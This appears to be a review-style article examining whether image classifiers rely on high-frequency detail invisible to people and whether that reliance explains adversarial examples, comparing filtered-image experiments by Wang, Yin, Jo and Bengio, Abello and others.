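# Image classifiers' use of high-frequency detail that people cannot see, and its link to adversarial examples

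## High and low frequencies in an image, and three claims about classifiers

Image classifiers are models that assign a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Research on how they use fine detail has dealt mostly with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small grids of learned weights and pass the results through many layers. In 2019 two groups reported that such networks can label pictures correctly using detail that people barely see. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on photographs reduced to their fine detail and got more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found pictures that a network labelled correctly when given only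 the fine detail, but wrongly when given a copy that looked almost the same as the original.

A tiny, deliberately computed change to an image can also make these networks mislabel it, although a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and disagree about whether the networks' use of fine detail explains them.

### Splitting an image by frequency

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in each colour channel. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own fineness, direction, strength and position. For one channel of an image with N by N pixels, the sum is

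$$x(m,n)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} z(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i\,(um+vn)/N}$$

Here x(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel at (m,n). The exponential is a wave that completes u cycles along one side of the image and v cycles along the other. Its coefficient z(u,v) is a complex number that sets the wave's strength and the position of its crests. An image with N² pixels has N² coefficients, and adding up all the waves reproduces the image exactly.

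By convention, the coefficients sit in a square array called the Fourier spectrum, with the average brightness at the centre. A coefficient's distance from the centre is its spatial frequency in cycles per image, or the number of light-dark repetitions that fit across the picture. Slow changes in brightness appear near the centre, and rapid changes between neighbouring pixels appear far from it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates this with tree trunks, which have their power at low frequencies, and the fine structure of leaves, which adds power at high frequencies.

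To split an image x, Wang and colleagues drew a circle around the centre of the spectrum. Its radius r is the cutoff radius:

$$z_l(u,v)=\begin{cases} z(u,v) & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad z_h=z-z_l$$

Transforming z_l back into pixels gives the low-frequency component x_l, which looks like a blurred copy of the image. Transforming z_h back gives the high-frequency component x_h, and x_l and x_h add up to the original image. Low-pass filtering keeps x_l and high-pass filtering keeps x_h. Colour images go through the procedure one channel at a time.

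CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each channel has 1,024 coefficients, and each cutoff keeps those inside its circle. The last column gives the share kept for a 224 by 224 image, the usual size for ImageNet, with 50,176 coefficients per channel.

| Cutoff radius r | Coefficients kept, 32 × 32 | Share kept, 32 × 32 | Share kept, 224 × 224 |
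|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 197 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 441 | 43% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 795 | 78% | 1.6% |

At r = 4, the "high-frequency" part of a CIFAR-10 image covers 95% of its spectrum and includes much that people can see. At r = 16, it covers only the corners of the spectrum, which hold the finest diagonal waves.

The same r also corresponds to coarser detail in a larger image. Twelve cycles across 32 pixels repeat about every 2.7 pixels, close to the finest pattern the grid can hold, while twelve cycles across 224 pixels repeat about every 19 pixels. Along a row or column the limit is two pixels per cycle, so a 32-pixel image stops at 16 cycles per image and a 224-pixel image at 112. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) accordingly uses frequency cutoffs of r = 11, 7 and 5 for its 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images,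 and 37 and 20 for its 224-pixel images.

Yin and colleagues kept a square of width B instead of a circle, and for high-pass filtering they centred it on the highest frequency. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, a high-pass filter of width 31 keeps 961 of the 1,024 coefficients, so the network still gets nearly the whole image. Results from different papers can be compared only after converting each filter's size into the number of coefficients it keeps.

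### How much energy lies at high frequencies

Most of a photograph's energy lies near the centre of the spectrum. The power of a coefficient, meaning its squared magnitude, falls off with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α. According to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), this pattern has been in the literature since 1987. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives α as about 2, and the photograph patches measured in *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) had a slope close to that. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports somewhat steeper slopes, with the distribution peaking at about 2.4.

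With α = 2, a coefficient at 16 cycles per image has on average 1/64 of the power, and 1/8 of the amplitude, of one at 2 cycles. Rings at higher frequencies contain more coefficients, so the total energy of a ring falls more slowly, roughly as 1/f. The high-frequency component is therefore weak but still present, and a network processes pixel values at the same precision whether or not a person would notice them.

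### What "imperceptible" can mean

Researchers often describe the high-frequency component as imperceptible, usually because its contrast is low. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that medium- and high-pass photographs typically look completely empty until someone raises their contrast, and that they remain hard to recognise even then. Papers therefore often rescale such images before printing them. Yin and colleagues subtracted the mean from each high-pass image and divided by its standard deviation, so the edges and textures in their figure are much stronger than in the filtered image. Wang and colleagues also rescaled filtered images to the normal pixel range before training networks on them, so those networks received amplified detail.

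Whether people can see a pattern also depends on how fine it appears, which changes with viewing distance. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 observers to find the finest pattern they could detect. For black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree of visual angle, or 47 cycles per degree. Some observers reached 120 pixels per degree, and the average for yellow-violet patterns was 53. These limits hold for strong contrast.

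The finest stripes along a row of a 224-pixel image are too fine for the average viewer to resolve only when the image spans less than about 2.4 degrees, or 2 centimetres at a distance of half a metre. In a CIFAR-10 image printed 3 centimetres wide and seen from the same distance, the finest detail along a row is under 5 cycles per degree, a tenth of the average limit. If a viewer cannot see the high-frequency part of that picture, it must be too faint, since the eye can easily resolve stripes of that width.

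People may also see detail without using it to recognise things. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, showed 14 people grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs with noise added in one frequency band at a time. Noise impaired recognition most in a band about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, around 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise well outside that band had little effect. In 76 networks given the same test, the sensitive band was 2.3 to 6 octaves wide and extended both above and below the human one.

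Much of the early work used small images, such as CIFAR-10's 32-pixel ones. An image that size contains nothing at 28 cycles per image or above, so what counts as high frequency on CIFAR-10 is coarser, relative to the frame, than the detail people rely on most in a larger photograph.

Wang and colleagues simplify all this by assuming that people perceive only x_l, while a CNN perceives both x_l and x_h. They claim that this holds in some cases, and give examples at r = 12. The assumption is too strong as a general statement about human sight, because no single cutoff separates visible from invisible frequencies at every contrast and viewing distance.

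### Adversarial perturbations and training against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, write it as the change τ that does the most damage within a fixed size:

$$\tau=\underset{\|\tau\|_p\le\epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\tau),\,y\big)$$

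Here f_θ is the classifier, y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and p is the norm used to measure that change. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), ε limits the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses maximum-norm budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value. Shao and colleagues describe perturbations at 3/255 as virtually imperceptible, and print an example at 30/255 only so that readers can see the pattern.

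Two standard attacks search for τ by following the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, often 20, and brings the result back inside the budget after each one.

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy on images attacked within a stated budget. Formally, an image counts as correctly classified only if no permitted change fools the classifier. Experimenters can only run particular attacks, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. In adversarial training, the classifier trains on attacked images and learns to label them correctly.

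On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network scored 85.6% on clean images, 10.7% under the FGSM attack and 0.3% under the PGD attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. After adversarial training, the same type of network scored 40.3% under PGD but only 70.7% on clean images.

### Three claims

Much of the writing on this subject joins several claims in a sentence. According to *The Shape of Events* (2026), for instance, CNNs use high-frequency texture as a key cue, "which makes them vulnerable" to attacks such as FGSM and PGD. The evidence bears on three separate claims:

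1. Detail that people cannot see is enough to predict an image's label well above chance.
2. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way, on whole images, use that detail.
3. Adversarial perturbations work by way of that use.

A classifier may not use all the detail that could help it predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained networks only on high-pass images, so their result shows that high frequencies contain predictive information. A network trained on whole images also has the low-frequency component, which is stronger and, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, predicts the label better, so the network might ignore the high frequencies. In *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, a blog post on the paper, Wang (2020) claims only that nothing in ordinary training restricts networks to learning low frequencies, not that networks tend towards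 high frequencies.

A classifier's frequency reliance, meaning how much its predictions depend on a given band, must therefore be measured for each classifier. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that it varied with the training data. Their ordinarily trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

A classifier can use high-frequency detail without adversarial attacks depending on it. Wang and colleagues argue that if a prediction depends on x_h, the high-frequency part of an image, then changing x_h will change the prediction, and people may not notice. This establishes a possible route for an attack, but attackers need not take it, because a budget limits the size of a perturbation and not its frequency. Yin and colleagues found their ordinarily trained network to be fragile at almost every frequency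 except perhaps the very lowest, and concluded that a search for errors among low frequencies would easily succeed too. On their account, this is why removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop a determined attacker. The frequencies that do the damage also depend on the type of network. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), they were the middle and high frequencies for CNNs, and the low and middle ones for Transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

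The way researchers measure reliance can also mislead. Krishnamachari and colleagues compute it from the classifier's gradient and find that the result closely resembles the spectrum of a PGD perturbation. They note that this follows naturally, since PGD uses the same gradient. Shao and colleagues go further and use the spectrum of the perturbations as their measure of reliance. That is a reasonable way to find out where a classifier is sensitive, but it partly builds in the match between reliance and perturbations, so the match can't show that the classifier would resist attack if it relied on something else.

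To test whether relying on high frequencies makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, researchers have to change that reliance and attack the classifier again. Shao and colleagues did this and found that pushing networks towards low frequencies made them only modestly more robust. Wang's claim in 2020 was already more limited than the usual summary of his paper. He called the signal from high frequencies one of the roots of adversarial vulnerability, but said it does not account for all of it.

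## Predicting labels from filtered training images

Researchers test claim 1, that fine detail can predict a label by itself, by removing the rest of the image before training. The result depends heavily on the test images. A(S, T) is the accuracy of a network trained on images of type S and tested on images of type T. Claim 1 concerns A(high, high), where training and test images pass through the same high-pass filter. A(high, whole) measures whether a classifier trained on fine detail still works on ordinary pictures. The best-known experiments used different pairs, so their results seem to conflict.

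### The same filter in training and testing

Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on filtered ImageNet photographs and tested it on photographs filtered in the same way. Severe low-pass filtering makes the photographs look like globs of colour, but the network still labelled more than 30% of them correctly. Severe high-pass filtering makes them nearly invisible, and the network labelled more than 50% correctly. Guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time.

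Yin and colleagues plot accuracy against filter width and state only those two thresholds in the text. Across the curves as a whole, accuracy drops much faster as the filter removes low frequencies than as it removes high ones, which suggests that the coarse part of the image is the better predictor. The two thresholds do not show that fine detail predicts better, because they come from different filters at different severities.

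In a separate experiment, the same group trained networks on images passed through milder filters and reported exact accuracies. For CIFAR-10, they used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a wider relative of ResNet-50. Each filter keeps a square of coefficients, and the square's width, B, determines the share of coefficients kept.

| Images in training and testing | Coefficients kept per channel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
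| CIFAR-10, unfiltered | 1,024 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass, B = 15 | 225 (22%) | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, high-pass, B = 31 | 961 (94%) | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, unfiltered | 50,176 | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, low-pass, B = 45 | 2,025 (4%) | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, high-pass, B = 223 | 49,729 (99%) | 75.0% |

The two high-pass filters in the table remove only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly along a row or a column, so their results provide almost no evidence about invisible detail. The ImageNet low-pass filter removes much more, cutting everything finer than 22 cycles per image along either axis, but the network lost only 5.4 points. Detail above that limit therefore added little to what the network could get from the coarse part of the picture. Fine detail could still be a good predictor on its own, since the coarse and fine parts of a photograph usually indicate the same label.

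Yin and colleagues suspect that these nearly invisible cues are related to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Training on one component and testing on whole images

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency component of CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on the unfiltered images. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data. A ResNet-18 trained on whole images reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance.

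| Cutoff radius r | Low-pass: training accuracy | Low-pass: accuracy on original test images | High-pass: training accuracy | High-pass: accuracy on original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

Three of the four high-pass networks did about as well as guessing. The fourth, at r = 4, reached only 20%, even though its training images kept 975 of their 1,024 coefficients. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on high-pass filtered images with almost the same number of coefficients, 961, scored 93.8%. The filters remove different coefficients and the networks differ too, but the most important difference is probably that Yin and colleagues tested on filtered images, while Wang and colleagues put the low frequencies back for testing.

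Restoring the low frequencies changes the input a great deal. If power falls off as 1/f², the part of a CIFAR-10 image beyond r = 12 holds only about an eighth of the image's energy, excluding average brightness. A network trained only on x_h was never trained to ignore the other seven eighths. The high-frequency detail was also much fainter in the full images than in training, because x_h had been rescaled before training.

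The change is much smaller for a network trained on x_l, because the original image only adds the weak high-frequency component. The design therefore favours the low frequencies, regardless of which band predicts the label better.

The training accuracies of 94% to 99% in the high-pass column are no evidence of a usable signal, because a network can memorise its training images. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels, which left nothing general to learn, and it reached a comparable training accuracy after 300 passes through the data instead of 100. Showing a usable signal would require accuracy on new high-pass images, but Table 1 of the paper reports accuracy on new images only for whole images.

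Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high frequencies, and use this to explain why networks learn low frequencies first in ordinary training. That is a fair reading if "generalizable" means useful on whole images, but these figures don't show that high frequencies fail to predict the label.

They also conjecture that batch normalisation may help a network learn from such a faint signal. This common layer rescales a network's internal values for each batch of training images, which may bring weak signals up to the level of strong ones. They trained networks with and without the layer on only low-frequency components, which contain little faint detail to amplify. The layer did not always improve accuracy, and it helped less as the radius shrank. This fits the conjecture but is only indirect evidence, because the comparison used low-pass training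 images, not high-pass ones.

### Crossing every training set with every test set

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) had already measured how much a mismatch between training and test images can reduce accuracy. They wanted to explain how networks could do so well on new photographs and so badly on adversarial ones. They proposed that networks learn surface regularities that training and test photographs happen to share, rather than high-level concepts.

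To test this, they needed images that people would recognise as easily as the originals but that had different Fourier statistics. They made two altered versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). The first is low-pass filtered, with a cutoff radius of 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients, and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 61. The second uses a random mask that deletes each coefficient with a probability of 10%. The mask is the same for every image in a dataset but differs between colour channels. They left out MNIST (handwritten digits) because the digits became hard to recognise after filtering. For the other two datasets, they show sample pictures as evidence that people can still recognise the objects, but they did not test this with viewers.

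They then trained residual networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested every network on all three. They print error rates. As accuracies, the results for the 200-layer network on CIFAR-10 are:

| Training images | Original test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% | 18.2 points |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% | 10.7 points |
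| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% | 28.3 points |
| All three together | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 1.9 points |

The network trained on original images lost 18.2 points on low-pass test images. Very little of that loss comes from missing information, because a network trained on low-pass images scored 92.9% on the same images, only 1.9 points below the best result on originals. The remaining 16 points or so come from a mismatch between training and test images.

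On SVHN the pattern was the same but the gaps were smaller, at 6.4 points for the network trained on originals and 7.9 for the one trained on randomly filtered images. Depth made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 the largest gap was 28.3 points for both the 92-layer and the 200-layer network. Jo and Bengio used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be noise, but large ones are unlikely to be.

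The penalty also depends on which kind of image is used for training and which for testing. The network trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images did slightly better on the originals than on low-pass test images, so the high frequencies missing from its training did not lower its accuracy. Wang and colleagues' low-pass network at r = 12, a slightly larger radius, scored about 10 points lower than the same kind of network trained on whole images, while Jo and Bengio's scored about 1 point lower. Jo and Bengio trained much deeper networks and used random flips and crops, and Wang and colleagues' rescaling may also have contributed to the difference. How well a classifier transfers from one component to whole images depends on how it is trained as well as on the images.

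Jo and Bengio take the gaps they found as evidence that networks do not learn high-level abstractions. This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because a network that fails on low-pass pictures depends on something the filter changed but may also have learned a good deal about shape. Training on all three versions together nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10, so the networks could handle all of them, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this amounts to learning the concepts. They compare it to adversarial training, which protects a network against some attacks but leaves it vulnerable to others.

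They trained no network on high frequencies alone, so their results don't bear directly on claim 1, but the results do make Wang and colleagues' near-chance scores easier to understand. Accuracy fell by as much as 28 points between versions of the same pictures that, judging by the samples, people can still recognise. Wang and colleagues made a much larger change by training on the high-frequency component and testing on whole images.

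### Newer experiments on textures and fine-grained categories

Most of this work used photographs of everyday objects, in which overall shape is a good guide to the label. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, repeated the matched design on images where texture matters more, including tissue samples under a microscope, fabrics and ground surfaces, with CIFAR-10 for comparison. They trained ResNet-50, the smaller MobileNet-V3 and two Transformers from scratch at every level of filtering.

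The researchers filtered the images with the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform but uses only cosine waves. It produces a grid of coefficients with the lowest frequency in one corner. They removed coefficients one diagonal at a time, starting from either that corner or the opposite one.

Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on the texture datasets by up to 10%. On 40 classes of ground surface, ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% on unfiltered images over six training settings with one optimiser. Removing the first diagonal of frequencies raised the average to 76.0%, and removing the first four raised it to 76.8%. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain was 0.6 points, against a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing more than six diagonals sharply reduced accuracy.

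This is strong evidence that a network can do well without the lowest frequencies, but it isn't evidence about invisible detail. The first diagonal holds one coefficient per channel, the average level of that colour, and removing it accounts for most of the gain on ground surfaces. The first eight diagonals hold only 36 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel of a 224-pixel image. The experiment counts everything beyond them as "higher frequency", so nearly all of a picture's visible texture and outline remains. Şirin and colleagues attribute the lowest frequencies to background effects such as shading and the camera, which would explain why removing them helps.

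The gains held in 10 of the 12 combinations of four networks and three texture datasets. The exceptions were the two Transformers on fabrics. Şirin and colleagues think Transformers rely more on low frequencies, and the fabric pictures, which show people modelling clothes, contain more distracting background than the other datasets.

They also tested larger models pretrained by other groups on unfiltered images, keeping the models fixed and training only a final layer. As they removed low frequencies from the ground-surface images, accuracy rose by up to 1.5% with DINOv2 (86 million parameters), stayed level at first with DINOv3 (840 million), and dropped sharply with CLIP (151 million), which had learned from pairs of images and captions. Because these models learned their features from unfiltered images, the results reflect how well those features tolerate filtering more than what the filtered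 images contain.

This study leaves ImageNet to future work, so it does not update Yin and colleagues' figure of 50%. It also misreports Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 cutoff as 4.25, the value they used for SVHN.

*Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) comes closer to measuring how useful fine detail is. It reports results for a ResNet-18 on 518-by-518-pixel images from a fine-grained dataset, whose categories differ in small details. The paper compares seven low-pass-filtered versions of the dataset with increasing kernel sizes (the width of the filter's window in pixels) and seven high-pass-filtered versions with the same kernel sizes. With low-pass filtering, accuracy first rose slightly and then collapsed at the largest kernels. The paper suggests that mild blurring removes noise and heavier blurring removes the edges that distinguish the categories. With high-pass filtering, accuracy declined only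 gradually. Kernel sizes don't convert directly to a cutoff radius, so these results are hard to compare with Yin and colleagues' curves, but they make it plausible that the value of high frequencies depends on how similar the categories are.

### A signal that is available and one that a network uses

Even a high A(high, high) would not establish claim 2, but Yin and colleagues move quickly to it from claim 1. They write that because high-frequency features help on new images, it is not so surprising that networks use them. As support, they cite another group's experiment on a modified version of MNIST in which the position of one pixel gives away the label. Networks trained on those images do badly when the pixel is missing. The experiment shows that networks will use an easy cue when one is available. It is less obvious that they use high-frequency detail in photographs, because they could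 rely on the low-frequency component instead.

A network does not always use whatever predicts the label. In Şirin and colleagues' experiment on photographs of ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 trained on whole images reached 69%, while the network trained without the average colour reached 76%. Whole images contain everything that the filtered ones do, so the ResNet-50 could in principle have ignored the average colour and matched the 76%. Ordinary training therefore left useful information in the images unused.

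They explain this with earlier theoretical work on simplified networks. Features that separate the classes in a simple way produce larger and steadier gradients, so a network learns them first. Once it fits the labels with those features, it responds less to the others. If so, high-frequency detail could be highly predictive and still play a small part in an ordinarily trained classifier. The theory doesn't establish how often this happens with photographs of objects, and on CIFAR-10 Şirin and colleagues found almost no gain from removing the low frequencies.

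## Filtering the images shown to trained classifiers

Researchers test claim 2, that ordinary training leads classifiers to use fine detail, by training on whole images and filtering only the test images. This gives values of A(whole, low) and A(whole, high). If accuracy falls when a filter removes a band, the predictions depended on that band in some way. For example, Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 network lost 18 points of accuracy on low-pass images.

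### Eight pictures labelled from fine detail

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on whole CIFAR-10 images, then split test images into low- and high-frequency components at r = 12. They show eight examples, including a truck, a cat, an airplane and a ship. In each one, the network correctly classifies the whole image and the high-frequency component alone, which a person can barely make out, but misclassifies the low-frequency component, which looks almost the same as the original.

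These eight examples were selected because they fit the pattern, so they prove that it occurs but not how often. Chance alone would produce many such cases. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, between 18% and 23% of the test images must have gone from right to wrong under low-pass filtering. If a similar share did so here, and the network purely guessed on high-pass images, one guess in ten would still be right, and around 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would show the same pattern.

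One check in the paper suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. Singular value decomposition writes an image as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and people use it to remove noise by dropping the weak ones. Wang and colleagues put the strong patterns in one copy of each image and the weak ones in another, then looked for images that the network labelled correctly from the weak patterns and wrongly from the strong ones. They found far fewer than with the frequency split, and concluded that the network exploits more than random noise. The comparison is only suggestive, because the strong patterns may have preserved more of the image than the low-pass filter did, in which case the network would have mislabelled fewer of the strong-pattern copies.

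### What a network learns first

To see when a network learns each frequency component, the same group trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled labels. At each stage of training, they measured accuracy on low-pass filtered copies of the training images at r = 4, 8, 12 and 16.

The network trained on true labels correctly labelled about 40% of the severely blurred r = 4 copies after one pass through the data. The network trained on shuffled labels learned almost nothing it could apply to these copies, even after 300 passes. Wang and colleagues infer that a network trained on true labels learns the low frequencies first and adds the high ones later to raise its training accuracy, while a network that has to memorise treats the two alike.

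The first half of that inference is well supported. Both networks were tested on the same blurred copies, so their unfamiliar look can't by itself explain why one network did so much better. The second half is weaker, because the curves cover only low-pass copies. A network that memorises each picture's specific features would fail on a heavily blurred copy whichever frequencies it had used, so the failure at r = 4 doesn't show that the tested network gave equal weight to both components.

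Their explanation for the order is that people organised and labelled the dataset, so the labels follow what people see, which is mostly in the low frequencies. They also suggest that researchers have kept the training methods that scored well over many years and dropped the rest, and that the remaining methods may happen to favour what people favour. If so, the preference for low frequencies comes partly from which methods got published.

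### Training choices that change the reliance

They therefore tested common training methods one at a time, again tracking accuracy on filtered images through training. A network that does about as well on low-pass copies as on whole images makes little use of the high-frequency detail. The table gives the direction of each method's effect, as they describe it from their plots.

| Change to the CIFAR-10 set-up | Effect on accuracy | Effect on use of high frequencies |
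|---|---|---|
| Larger batches (more images per training step) | Lower, with a smaller gap between training and test | Less |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | About the same | About the same |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) | About the same | Much more |
| Batch normalisation | Training accuracy rises faster | More, but also more use of low frequencies, especially at r = 4 and 8 |
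| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | Lower, with a smaller gap | Less at r = 12 and 16, more at r = 4 |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in place of Adam | Not described | Much more |
| ResNet in place of LeNet, AlexNet or VGG | Higher, with a smaller gap | Less |

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time and kept everything else the same, apparently including a learning rate of 0.0001. That rate is normal for Adam, which rescales each step, but very small for plain SGD, so the SGD result may describe a poorly tuned network. Wang and colleagues also treat a small gap between training and test accuracy as a sign that a network behaves more like a person, but the gap can shrink simply because training accuracy falls, and larger batches lowered both accuracies.

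The effect of adversarial training depended on the filter radius. The adversarially trained network hardly reacted to losing the finest detail, beyond r = 12, but it was sensitive to frequencies beyond r = 4, which the ordinary network ignored. In a 32-pixel image, the frequencies beyond r = 4 include most outlines.

### Object detection

Wang and colleagues ran one test outside classification, using a RetinaNet detector built on ResNet-50 to find and label objects in photographs from COCO, a standard detection benchmark. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are correct, averaged over categories. The detector scored 35.6% on 5,000 images. When the images were split at r = 128, it scored 27.5% on the low-frequency component and 10.7% on the high-frequency component.

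The detector thus kept about 30% of its original score on high-pass images, although it had never trained on any. The loss on low-pass images is less informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, small objects blur until people can't recognise them either. They were more interested in 1,684 images in which the detector did better on some object after low-pass filtering. They could see no reason for this and took it as further evidence that networks and people perceive images differently. However, gains on a few objects in a third of the images are not surprising, because a COCO photograph often contains many objects and almost any small change to it will raise some scores and lower others.

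### Removing one band at a time

A single cutoff divides the spectrum into two parts of very unequal strength, and the experimenter chooses where it falls. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to avoid both problems. They divided the spectrum into rings around the centre, with the boundaries set so that each ring holds an equal share of the "energy" of an average test image. They then removed one ring at a time and measured the fall in accuracy:

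$$I(b)=A(\text{whole},\text{whole})-A(\text{whole},\text{whole without ring } b)$$

The researchers always kept the average brightness, because removing it severely distorts the picture. They divided the frequencies of the 32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN into five rings, each with 20% of the energy. The 160-pixel images came from VGGFace2, a set of faces, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals. For these, they used ten rings with 10% each. They trained three families of convolutional network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on every dataset.

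The dataset affected the results far more than the network did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell most when the third or fourth ring from the centre was removed, and on SVHN when the second or third was. On the animal and face datasets, lower frequencies tended to be more important. The network family changed the size of the accuracy drops but not their pattern across the rings, and deeper networks gave similar results to shallow ones.

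Abello and colleagues also divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels from removing the ring. The middle and higher rings scored highest on this ratio in every dataset. The ratio is meant to show where an attacker would get the most errors for the least change. It is less suitable for deciding whether a classifier uses a ring, because a ring with very little power gives a tiny denominator and will score high even if removing it lowers accuracy only modestly.

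Their definition of energy also affects where the rings fall, because they use the magnitude of each coefficient, not its square. Magnitude falls with frequency about as fast as the number of coefficients at each frequency grows, so rings of equal total magnitude are about equally wide. By a rough calculation on that basis, the third and fourth CIFAR-10 rings together span frequencies from about 9 to 18, measured as the sum of horizontal and vertical frequency. More than half of the coefficients in these two rings lie inside the circle of r = 12 that Wang and colleagues used, and so belong to what they call the low-frequency component.

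This fits the conclusion of Abello and colleagues that "mid-frequency" bias would be a better name than high-frequency bias. They found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and think it unlikely to explain all of the networks' brittleness. In their example pictures from SVHN, removing the second or third ring blurs the digit enough to confuse a person as well, so the largest losses on that dataset came from detail that people also need. On CIFAR-10, removing the fourth ring barely changes how the picture looks but still lowers the networks' accuracy considerably. That result is closer to claim 2, about invisible detail.

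The two groups agree only in part about architecture. Wang and colleagues reported, based on CIFAR-10, that VGG networks rely more on higher frequencies. Abello and colleagues saw signs of this on the larger images but not on CIFAR-10.

### What a filter changes besides the frequencies

All these experiments test a network on a kind of image that was not in its training data. The drop in accuracy therefore combines two effects, because filtering removes information and also makes the images differ from those used in training. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, the second effect caused most of the drop.

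The balance between lost information and unfamiliar input can differ within a single task. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) describes networks that examine lesions in medical images. Low-pass filtering at test time made them less confident and worse at separating the classes for every subgroup of lesions. This test alone could not separate the two causes, but the researchers also trained new networks with the same filter applied. For microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), this helped only slightly, so the filter had removed information that the networks needed. For soft-tissue lesions, it greatly reduced the effect, so much of the original loss had come from the unfamiliar input.

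The filter's shape also matters, because the abrupt cutoff that Wang and colleagues used leaves ripples beside each sharp edge, an effect known as ringing. The brightness overshoots by about 9% of the edge's height. For an edge that spans half the pixel range, that is about 11/255, more than the 8/255 by which a standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel. A person could easily overlook ripples of that size, but a network might mislabel the low-pass image because of them. Removing fine waves and adding ripples are two descriptions of the same arithmetic, so no analysis of the hard-cut image can show which description better explains the error.

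A smooth filter, such as a Gaussian blur, avoids ringing but lets through a little of the unwanted band, and the low frequencies are so strong that a little can matter. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compares a hard filter with a smooth one, the Butterworth filter, on a different task, identifying which dataset an image came from. Both gave high accuracy at most thresholds, for low-pass and high-pass images alike. The hard high-pass filter gave higher accuracy at a threshold of 150 than at 115, although the higher threshold removes more of the image. Accuracy on filtered images evidently doesn't closely track how much information is left in them.

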